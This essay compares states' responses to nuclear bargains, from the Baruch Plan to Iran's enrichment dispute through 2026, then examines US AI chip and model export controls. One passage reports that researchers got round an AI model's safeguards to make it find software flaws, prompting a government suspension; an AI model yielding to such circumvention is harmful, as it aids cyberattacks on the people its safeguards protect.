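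A plant that enriches uranium to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suitable for reactor fuel, has done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in a bomb. At 60 per cent, it has done about 99 per cent of the work. If a plant starts with 140 atoms, one of them uranium-235, it has to remove about 113 of the others to reach 3.67 per cent, and only 26 more to reach 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but the standard measure of enrichment effort gives much the same answer.

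Operators can bring enriched uranium gas to weapons grade by feeding it back through the same centrifuges. Inspectors can check what a plant makes today, but they cannot stop its owner from expelling them. American negotiators therefore worry about "breakout", the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb.

### The argument over Article IV

Iran says the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT includes making nuclear fuel, although the article does not mention enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that other parties to the treaty share Iran's reading, while the United States says the article confers no right to enrich.

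The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly supports Iran's claim. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not break the treaty if the work was under inspection. American officials had told Japan much the same about research. Nobody called West Germany's joint enrichment project with Britain and the Netherlands a violation.

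Washington has a stronger case on Iran's conduct. Article IV protects only activities that respect the ban on making weapons, and Iran hid its enrichment work from inspectors for years. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and the UN Charter puts such orders above other treaties. Iran calls the orders unlawful. Even if they are valid, a breach of the inspection rules is a stronger reason to make a state stop until others can trust it again than to make it stop forever.

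### From the Shah to the talks of 2003 to 2005

Iran first complained about unequal nuclear terms when it was an American ally. In 1974 the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, announced plans for about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. He ordered reactors from West Germany, lent France a billion dollars for an enrichment plant called Eurodif, and took an indirect stake of about 10 percent in it. The United States wanted a veto over whether Iran could separate plutonium from American-supplied fuel, and Iranian negotiators objected to conditions that other buyers did not face. A 1978 draft agreement kept the veto but promised to treat Iran as well as any other state. The 1979 revolution came before anyone signed it. The Shah may also have wanted nuclear weapons. He told a French interviewer in 1974 that Iran would have them sooner than people thought, and his government then denied the remark.

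After the revolution, the West German builders left the reactors at Bushehr unfinished, and France did not deliver enriched uranium from Eurodif, although Iran still owned a share in the company. Iranian officials have cited this cut-off ever since as the reason to make fuel at home. But in 1987 Iran secretly bought centrifuge designs from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors then found that Iran had imported uranium and tested centrifuges without reporting it.

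Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran from 2003, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment. In the Paris Agreement of November 2004, the Europeans accepted that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation. Iran expected to resume enrichment under closer inspection, but in August 2005 the Europeans offered fuel supplies, trade and political cooperation in return for a binding promise to stay out of fuel-making, which the two sides would review after ten years. Iran rejected the package and restarted the plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. It resumed enrichment work in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

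### The 2015 agreement

The next negotiators avoided the question of whether Iran had a right to enrich. Their 2013 interim text, in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, promised that Iran would fully enjoy "its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and envisaged a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". Iran's president said the world had recognised his country's right to enrich, but the American secretary of state said it had not.

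Iran reached the final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) and NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, summarize the main limits on enrichment.

| Limit | Term |
|---|---|
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
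| Stockpile of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| 6,104 centrifuges installed, of which 5,060 may enrich | 10 years |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | 15 years |

According to Mint, the agreement's 300 kg limit was measured by the weight of the gas. That much gas contained about 200 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of what Iran would have needed to make one bomb. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened breakout time from two or three months to a year. Inspectors would also watch Iran's centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25.

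Iran's obligations under the 2015 nuclear deal were stricter than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state, but the text let Iran avoid acknowledging this. The text, reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal*, describes the limits as Iran's "voluntary commitments" under its own long-term plan. It also promises that Iran will eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state, and says the deal sets no precedent for interpreting the NPT. The Arab Center Washington DC's *Iran’s Nuclear Leverage Survives the War* (2026) concludes that the deal "effectively recognized" limited enrichment. The deal did so without any American statement that Iran had a right to enrich. According to the United Nations' *7488th Meeting (AM)*, the Security Council was to take the Iranian issue off its agenda after ten years.

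Opponents in Washington and Israel most disliked the agreement's expiry dates, because once the limits lapsed, Iran could lawfully build a large enrichment industry and be weeks from a bomb. President Trump cited this, among other faults, when he withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran waited a year and then exceeded them step by step. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. If the agreement had survived, its caps on enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until about 2031.

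### Bombing and bargaining, 2025 and 2026

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened talks with Iran. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round, and American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan about a week later. The Pentagon thought the strikes had set the programme back one to two years, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA until the country's security council confirmed that Iran's sites were safe and that other states respected its right to enrich. In September Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 agreement to restore the UN sanctions, including the order to stop enriching. Iran declared the agreement over in October.

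Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes. Outlook India cites the IAEA's estimate that Iran had held 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which by the agency's measure is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kg of it was probably still in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran has not told the agency how much survived.

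The two governments talked again in Geneva in February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, and their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in early April.

Vice President JD Vance then led the American side at talks in Islamabad, where he asked Iran to stop enriching for 20 years and to send all its highly enriched uranium abroad. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) reports that the Iranians offered to stop for a "single digit" number of years and to dilute the uranium inside Iran under supervision. Vance left after a day. Michigan Public's *No Deal* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that Iran had "chosen not to accept our terms".

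On 17 June the two presidents signed a 14-point memorandum that ended the war on paper and gave negotiators 60 days to reach a final deal. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, prints it in full. The United States promised to lift its naval blockade, end all sanctions on an agreed schedule, and arrange with regional partners a plan of at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran. Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed that its enriched uranium would, at a minimum, be diluted on site. The two sides agreed only to discuss enrichment. An earlier draft had required Iran to halt enrichment in the meantime, according to Outlook India, but under the signed text Iran was to keep to the "status quo". The practical difference was probably small because Iran's plants were wrecked, but Iran did not have to sign a promise to stop. American officials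 said that Iran had made further nuclear commitments in private.

Fighting resumed within two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships. The memorandum expired in mid-August. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes its failure to the dispute over Hormuz, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether the nuclear terms could have worked. In early December the United States was again blockading Iranian ports. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that no direct talks were planned, because Iran wanted Washington to lift sanctions and end the blockade first. Vance's side would not make concessions to get a meeting, and Trump had put off any decision until the new year.

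### Five years or twenty

Before the war, Iran offered in Geneva to suspend enrichment for up to five years. It made much the same offer in Islamabad, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Babel's *The US insisted in the negotiations that Iran abandon its nuclear program*. The Americans moved further. Trump had wanted a permanent ban, but on 15 May he told reporters that "twenty years is enough" if the guarantee was real (Davenport and Rostampour 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). A month later he suggested that he would accept 15 years (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Iran still wanted a shorter term.

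The dispute was partly ordinary haggling over the number of years, but a suspension of any length, unlike a permanent ban, lets Iran say that it has kept its right to enrich. West Germany and Italy made a similar distinction in the 1960s, when they insisted on a treaty of 25 years rather than an indefinite one.

The length of a suspension also matters for practical reasons. Iran said in July 2025 that it was not enriching because of the damage to its plants, and American officials then expected Fordow to need at least two years of repair. A five-year suspension would therefore prevent only a few years of actual enrichment. Over 20 years, most of Iran's experienced engineers would retire, and it might have to rebuild their expertise from very little. Vance expressed the American objection in October, when he asked whether Iran could rebuild its enrichment capacity "five years from now", after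 Trump had left office.

By autumn the compromise had faded. Trump was calling for "zero uranium enrichment", and Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reported in November that Washington wanted a written guarantee against future enrichment. Vance demanded only a "meaningful" reduction in capacity. A senior Iranian official told Reuters that American recognition of the right to enrich was a "red line", but that Iran could discuss the scale later.

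### The Emirates' promise

The United Arab Emirates, across the Gulf from Iran, gave up the same technology without resistance. In a 2009 nuclear trade agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or separate plutonium on its territory. South Korean companies then built four reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. American officials call these terms the "gold standard" and have pressed other buyers to accept them.

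The United Arab Emirates had no enrichment plant to close and no corps of scientists to disappoint, hosted American forces, and wanted reactors quickly. It still asked for equality with its neighbours. Its agreement with the United States says the terms must be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, and lets the Emirates ask to renegotiate if another state gets better ones. After the 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to enrich, the Emirati ambassador in Washington reportedly told a senior congressman that his country no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich, though it has not acted on this. Saudi Arabia resisted making the same promise for years.

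Iran compares itself with Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil, which all enrich uranium under inspection, and with India, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but regained nuclear trade in 2008 while keeping its bombs. Unlike Iran, none of the first four hid a plant from inspectors, although Brazil's navy began its centrifuge work in secret before Brazil joined the treaty.

### Equality, a weapons option and broken agreements

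Iran has almost no civil use for the uranium it enriches. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia fuels Iran's one power reactor and in May 2025 also delivered fuel for the research reactor in Tehran. The association lists pride, a wish for a secure fuel supply, bargaining leverage and the option of a bomb among Iran's likely motives for enriching.

There is good evidence that rank matters to Iran. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi has called enrichment "the achievement of our scientists" and "very dear to us". Such statements are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with how Iran has bargained. In 2015 it accepted severe limits that would eventually give way to equal treatment, and it now insists on the principle of enrichment but leaves the amount open. Iran's monarchy, which was friendly to Washington, also resisted unequal terms in the 1970s.

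The secret purchases of the 1980s do not fit that explanation, because a state that wanted only equal treatment had every reason to declare its plants, as Japan did. American intelligence also concluded that Iran ran a weapons programme until late 2003, which Mint describes as aimed at a missile warhead. A power programme does not need uranium enriched to 60 per cent either. Yet Iran could have tried to build a bomb at any point in the years before June 2025 and apparently did not, so the evidence suggests that it kept the option in reserve. The 2015 agreement cannot settle the matter, because a government willing to wait for a bomb would also have liked its expiry dates.

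Distrust best explains why Iran has hardened its terms for the uranium it already has. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran shipped most of its stockpile to Russia. Since then, the United States has abandoned that agreement and twice joined attacks on Iran while talks were under way. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, now says that not a gram will leave. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly believes that sending the uranium abroad would make the country more vulnerable to attack. Iran could enrich diluted uranium again if the United States broke its word, but it could not recover uranium it had handed over. Araghchi asked in November what the point of an agreement was if "it is violated two months later and war resumes".

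But Iran refused to give up enrichment in 2005, long before Trump took office, so distrust of him cannot be the original reason. Iranian leaders probably refused because they wanted both equal standing and the option to build weapons, and they never had to choose between the two because the same plant served both.

Iran's bargain also lacks the protection that West Germany and Japan received from their patron. The state making demands of Iran has bombed it, and the closest thing to a security guarantee Iran received, the mutual promise in June 2026 not to attack, lasted about two weeks. Mehr News' *Iran uranium reserves used in compatible with needs* summarises an interview in which Araghchi said that Iran's official policy on nuclear weapons had not changed. He also called the question of staying in the NPT a serious debate, with valid arguments on both sides.

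## What separated refusers from acceptors

The United States had promised to defend West Germany and Japan when it wanted them to forgo nuclear weapons, but it has bombed Iran while seeking an end to Iranian enrichment. Protection is therefore the obvious candidate for what separated refusers from acceptors, and the table compares it with four other features of the bargains. In the table, the "asset" is whatever the two sides were bargaining over, such as a fleet, a missile or an enrichment plant.

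| State and offer | Could it build alone, and how fast? | Believable guarantee? | Rival exempt from limits? | Who would control the asset? | Could the terms end? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, 4 years, with a stolen design | None | Yes, the United States until the last stage | An international authority | Yes, but Washington would choose when to disarm | Refused, tested in 1949 |
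| China: Soviet protection and joint fleet, 1954–59 | Yes, 5 years after the 1959 letter, building on Soviet aid | An alliance that Mao doubted | Yes, the United States | Moscow and Beijing jointly | Not specified | Refused joint ownership, took aid, tested in 1964 |
| Britain: Polaris, 1962 | Bomb: yes, under 6 years. Missile: many years | Yes, NATO | Yes, the Soviet Union | Britain, with American-made missiles | No end date, but Britain could act alone in a crisis | Accepted |
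| France: Polaris, 1962–63 | Bomb: yes, about 6 years. Submarine missiles: 9 more years | NATO, which de Gaulle doubted | Yes, the Soviet Union | France, within a NATO force | France could take its force back | Refused, built its own |
| West Germany: NPT, 1968–75 | Probably, but it never tried alone | Yes, NATO | Yes, the Soviet Union | The United States kept the weapons, Germany its civil plants | Yes, 25-year term and a right to leave | Accepted |
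| Japan: NPT, 1970–76 | Probably, but it never tried | Yes, American treaty | Yes, China and the Soviet Union | The United States kept the weapons, Japan its civil plants | As for West Germany | Accepted |
| South Korea: NPT and American pressure, 1975–76 | Not soon without an imported plutonium plant | Yes, but American troop cuts had shaken it | Yes, North Korea was outside the treaty | The United States | As for West Germany | Accepted under threat |
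| India: NPT, 1968 | Yes, in 1 year by its own scientist's estimate, tested in 1974 | None | Yes, China | India, with inspectors in its plants | As for West Germany | Refused |
| Iran: limits on enrichment, 2005–26 | Yes, enriching since 2006 | None | Yes, Israel and the United States | 2005: foreign fuel suppliers. 2015: Iran | 2015: after 10 to 15 years | Accepted limits in 2015, refused to stop for good |

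### What each column explains

Every case in the table involved an exempt rival, so having one cannot explain why some states refused and others did not. India complained, accurately, that the treaty let China keep its bombs, but West Germany signed even though the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its own.

An end date did not separate refusers from acceptors either. India could have had the same 25-year term that West Germany and Italy fought for, but it stayed out of the treaty. Expiry dates probably helped to bring Iran into the 2015 agreement, though the agreement also lifted sanctions and let Iran keep its plants.

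Technical ability helps explain the choices of the least capable states, which gave up little by signing. Among states that could build a bomb, it predicts very little about which ones refused. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring and give a state more to lose from sanctions. Estimates of how long a bomb will take are also unreliable. Zhou Enlai expected China to need eight years without Soviet help, but it needed about five.

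Of the factors in the table, a security guarantee best separates acceptors from refusers. All four acceptors had an American promise of defence and American forces on their soil. The Soviet Union, India and Iran had no protector, and China had one that Mao distrusted. Only France refused a patron's terms despite having roughly the same promise of defence as West Germany.

But that column divides the states more neatly than the history supports. West Germany and South Korea accepted even though both feared that the Americans might leave. Since acceptors also doubted their guarantees, labeling guarantees "believable" for states that accepted and "doubted" for states that refused doesn't explain why they chose differently.

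### Wanting the bomb and getting the chance

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, the book that grew out of their 2014 article, give a security theory that does not rest on trust alone. They argue that a state acquires a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. Let B be the security it expects to gain, C the cost of the programme, W the cost to its adversary of attacking the programme, and L what the adversary would lose by letting it succeed. In simplified form, the state builds only if:

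B > C and W > L

An ally's protection lowers B by making a bomb less necessary. The ally might also retaliate against anyone who bombed the programme, which raises W. The conditions are therefore most favourable for a state whose ally is strong enough to shield the work but not reliable enough to make it unnecessary. Debs and Monteiro put Pakistan in the 1980s in this position.

They tested the theory on sixteen countries in detail and eleven more briefly, and found no state that built a bomb without facing a serious threat. Brazil is their best evidence. It had mastered the production of weapons-grade material by the 1980s and badly wanted prestige, but it had no dangerous enemy and never built a weapon. They also found no weak state that had succeeded without a powerful protector. The 2016 draft of the book classed Iran as too weak to cross the nuclear threshold without being attacked.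 Israel and the United States bombed Iran nine years later, which counts in the theory's favour because the judgement came first.

North Korea is harder to explain, because it tested a bomb in 2006 despite being far weaker than the United States and having no reliable ally. Debs and Monteiro answer that it could deter an attack by threatening South Korea with conventional weapons. That is plausible, but adding new sources of strength after the event makes the theory harder to disprove.

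Miller (2016) raises a different problem in *Article Review 50*, that the theory cannot explain why West Germany was interested in nuclear weapons at all. West Germany's only serious enemy was also America's enemy. It had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops were stationed there, and its own soldiers had physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO programme.

The theory also addresses a slightly different question, which is why some states build bombs. It therefore puts Britain and France in the same group and does little to explain why Britain accepted Polaris and France refused it. Debs and Monteiro say that France wanted more autonomy from Washington to pursue its broader strategic goals, and they count this as a security motive. De Gaulle would have agreed, but he would also have described that autonomy as a matter of France's rank.

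### Threats from allies

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gene Gerzhoy (2015) uses the case of West Germany between 1954 and 1969 to argue that guarantees often fail on their own, and that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. In Miller's summary, a state in a dangerous place will always want some insurance, because it can never be sure that its patron will still be there in twenty years. To stop the state's nuclear programme, the patron threatens to leave but promises to stay if the state gives the programme up. Whether this works depends on how much the state needs the patron's army.

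Twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including several with large American garrisons, which supports Gerzhoy's premise. The other fifteen did not, so protection was apparently enough for most clients.

Miller asks what kind of promise reassures an ally. Johnson seems to have revived German interest in a bomb by abandoning the multilateral force, which suggests that troops alone were not enough to reassure West Germany. According to *The Persistent Legacy*, a Wilson Center working paper, Washington compromised by giving West Germany a voice in NATO's nuclear planning but no control over the weapons.

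Gerzhoy's argument also looks stronger for the 1950s than for the late 1960s, when few German leaders were asking for a national bomb and American coercion had less to prevent. Van Hooft (2020), in a roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance*, reports that Lanoszka concludes American coercion mattered less than scholars assume. Lanoszka gives more weight to an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States, and thinks it is easier to stop an ally from starting a programme than to end one. South Korea and Taiwan, where American officials made explicit threats, fit Gerzhoy's argument better than West Germany does.

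American sanctions stopped weapons programmes that had already begun in only 3 of 22 cases, according to Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the successes don't appear in such counts, because states with much to lose never start a programme. In his study of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, only inward-looking regimes that depended little on the United States pursued a bomb after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s.

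Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the roundtable's reviewers, points out that the NPT took effect in 1970, only a few years before the American laws that Miller credits. The two changes came so close together that statistics can barely separate their effects. The distinction matters because a threat of punishment and a treaty that most governments think worth keeping are very different reasons to accept subordinate status.

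### What refusing would cost

These studies disagree about how often Washington threatened its friends, but they all depend on how much a state lost by refusing, which the table leaves out. France lost little because it kept its American protection. Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, similarly argues that American inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped pursuing nuclear weapons.

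Refusing would have been riskier for West Germany than it was for France. Debs and Monteiro argue that a West German bomb would have provoked Moscow enough for Washington to fear a war, while both superpowers tolerated the French one. South Korea risked losing the American troops that held back the North. Both states would have endangered their own protection by refusing the bargain.

The Soviet Union, India and Iran had no such protection to lose. India gave up decades of nuclear trade, and Iran has suffered far more from sanctions and war. Based on losses alone, one would have expected Iran to give in, but the United States had withdrawn from the 2015 agreement, so Iran had reason to doubt that it would gain anything by doing so. A year after that withdrawal, Miller (2019) recommended that governments work harder to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a state does strike a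 bargain.

States refused in two different situations. France could refuse because it would keep its protection anyway. The Soviet Union, India and Iran refused when nobody was offering protection they could rely on. China was in between, because it had a guarantee but doubted it.

### Leaders and rank

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compares France, India, Australia and Argentina. He argues that the leaders who decide to build a bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as facing a hostile outsider and as at least that outsider's equal. Fear makes them rate the threat higher, and pride makes them want to show what the nation can do. Debs and Monteiro reply that a leader's view of the outside world must come partly from the outside world, so the threats themselves may explain the decision to build a bomb.

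De Gaulle fits Hymans's description well. But the French bomb programme began before his presidency, so his personality cannot be why France had a bomb. His influence is clearer in the public refusal of Polaris.

In *Ascending Order*, Rohan Mukherjee (2022) looks at institutions instead of leaders to explain why rising powers sometimes challenge an order that helps them grow and at other times support one that constrains them. He argues that they want equal status with the established powers. They cooperate when membership is open and procedures are fair, but exclusion and unfairness often lead to conflict. The Carnegie Endowment lists his three cases as the United States and the laws of war at sea in the mid-nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear nonproliferation.

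The theory fits India, because the NPT's 1967 cut-off date excluded it from senior rank. It explains the other cases less well. The cut-off also excluded West Germany and Japan, yet both joined. France and China qualified for senior rank but stayed out of the treaty for 24 years. Mukherjee's emphasis on procedure could explain their refusal, since Washington and Moscow had written the text. West Germany and Japan are harder to explain, unless states that rely on an ally accept a lower rank than they otherwise would, which is much the same claim the security theories make.

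Japan's naval history also suggests that a state can accept subordinate status and later reject it. In 1922 Japan agreed by treaty to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and in 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

### Two comparisons

Britain and France are the best evidence that status mattered. They shared an enemy and an ally but answered similar offers differently. Britain's more urgent need for a missile and its more advanced technology explain part of the difference, but not why de Gaulle refused even to talk, or why France later stayed out of a treaty that would have imposed almost no burden on it. Status explains both decisions much better.

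India and Pakistan suggest the opposite. Pakistan belonged to American-sponsored alliances but still lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971. Its leaders began a weapons programme within weeks. In the late 1970s and 1980s Pakistan offered several times to sign the NPT if India did. Pakistan risked little by offering, since India was certain to refuse, but the offers fit a government that cared more about India's weapons than about the treaty's division of states into two classes. India talked far more about discrimination, yet it too had a stronger nuclear-armed neighbour and no dependable protector. Both stayed out of the treaty despite their different public arguments, which suggests that the arguments were not the main cause.

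In these cases, security mattered most in whether a state sought its own bomb. Capability mainly determined which states had a real choice. Status had more influence on the terms a state would tolerate, and it seems to have been decisive only when refusing did not endanger the state, as with China's refusal to let Moscow pay for a radio station and France's absence from the NPT.

### Problems with the evidence

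Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and they differ from one another in many ways. Statistical studies get more observations by counting every country in every year, but this does not create more decisions to study. Debs argues in Good Authority that the variables in such studies are many steps removed from the outcome and push several governments in competing directions at once.

A worse problem with the table is that five of its nine states were chosen because they refused. A feature all five share, such as resentment of unequal terms, may look like a cause of refusal even if states that accepted, such as Italy and Japan, felt the same resentment.

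States that never sought a bomb are the natural check on the security explanation, but they leave few records. Debs and Monteiro discuss four that earlier theories would have predicted to seek one: Greece, Saudi Arabia, Spain and Turkey. All four had American protection or close military ties with the United States. That supports the security explanation, but none had much of a nuclear industry in the 1960s, so they may simply have seen no point in trying.

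Leaders' stated reasons are unreliable, whether they cite principle or security. India's public case against the treaty included a principle that Husain had privately called tactical. Governments also cite security to hide other motives, because it is more respectable than pride and more useful in a negotiation. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. The weapons programme was already two years old, and he was trying to get Washington to lift an arms embargo.

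A single state's answers to different offers are better evidence, because its history and enemies change less from one offer to the next. Britain turned down American bombs in 1949, when most would have stayed in North America, and accepted American missiles for its own submarines in 1962. China refused a fleet owned jointly with the Soviet Union in 1958 and bought plans for Soviet vessels months later. Iran rejected a ban on making nuclear fuel in 2005 and accepted limits on its own plants in 2015. Other things had changed, especially the sanctions on Iran and the cancellation of Skybolt. But in all three cases the state refused an offer that would have left the weapons, vessels or fuel production wholly or partly under foreign control, and accepted one that let it keep them at home.

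## American AI offers and the answers to them, 2022 to 2026

The Baruch Plan and the NPT were texts that a government could accept or refuse, but no such text exists for advanced AI. As of December 2026, no government has formally offered a rival a permanent junior place in AI in return for benefits or protection, although researchers have proposed bargains of that kind. Since 2022 Washington has made a series of separate decisions about who may buy American chips and use American models, and it reversed some of them within weeks. Other governments have responded to licences, sales and speeches, so their answers are weaker evidence than the nuclear refusals.

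### Chips for China

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and of the equipment for making them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that some commentators described this as "choking off" Chinese access to advanced AI and compared it to the Cold War containment of the Soviet Union. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

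Washington asked China for no promise and offered it nothing, so China had no bargain to refuse. The closest nuclear parallel is President Johnson's 1964 ban on exports that would help France build strategic missiles.

Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, the strongest chip Nvidia could still sell to China, but it reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Patrons in the nuclear bargains rarely admitted so openly that they wanted the other side to depend on them.

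Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In 1957 China had accepted outdated Soviet missiles because it could not yet make its own, but by 2025 Huawei and other Chinese companies were making AI chips and would have lost customers to cheap imports. Beijing may also have been waiting for a better offer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, but Beijing did not fully open its market to that chip either.

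### Complete AI systems for partners

A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other adversaries could buy none. All other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, faced ceilings, which a government could raise by aligning its technology controls with Washington's. The European Commission objected because the rule put some EU members in the top group and others below it.

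This rule came closer than any other American document to dividing states into classes as the NPT does. It never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

Trump preferred to sell American AI abroad. His AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 proposed exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In an executive order the same day, he told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies assemble complete packages and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

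The programme would make a buyer dependent on the United States in the way Britain accepted at Nassau. Unlike the NPT, which asked Japan and West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons, it does not ask the buyer to forgo anything, so a country can import an American system and go on developing its own models. But the buyer needs American licences for the chips, and Washington can change the terms. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain how this fits with a programme for exporting American AI. If he carries this out, partners who planned around American-built data centres would lose much of what they expected.

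### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for cyber defence. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

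Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models stayed available.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an extra export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review.

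The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic says the letter gave no details, and that the government was reacting to a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software flaws. Anthropic also says weaker models could find the same flaws, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

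On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", which were American organisations, use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

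The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access with everyone else. Congress had treated Britain much the same in 1946, when it cut off a wartime partner while trying to deal with Soviet spies.

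The 1946 cut-off did far more damage, because it broke a promise between governments and lasted twelve years. In June 2026 customers lost a three-day-old commercial product for less than three weeks, and they could use other models in the meantime. But the later cut-off was much easier to impose, since it took one letter from a cabinet secretary and worked within hours. If the United States stopped servicing Britain's Trident missiles, the submarines already on patrol could still fire, whereas a customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot use it at all once the company switches it off.

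Washington has kept the power to do this again. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not cooperate with a voluntary pre-release review. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners.

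### China's answer

China refuses to depend on the United States for AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the party leadership that China must rely on itself and build AI hardware and software that it controls. The state had put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a new fund for the chip industry in 2024. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Once users have downloaded a model, a foreign government cannot switch it off.

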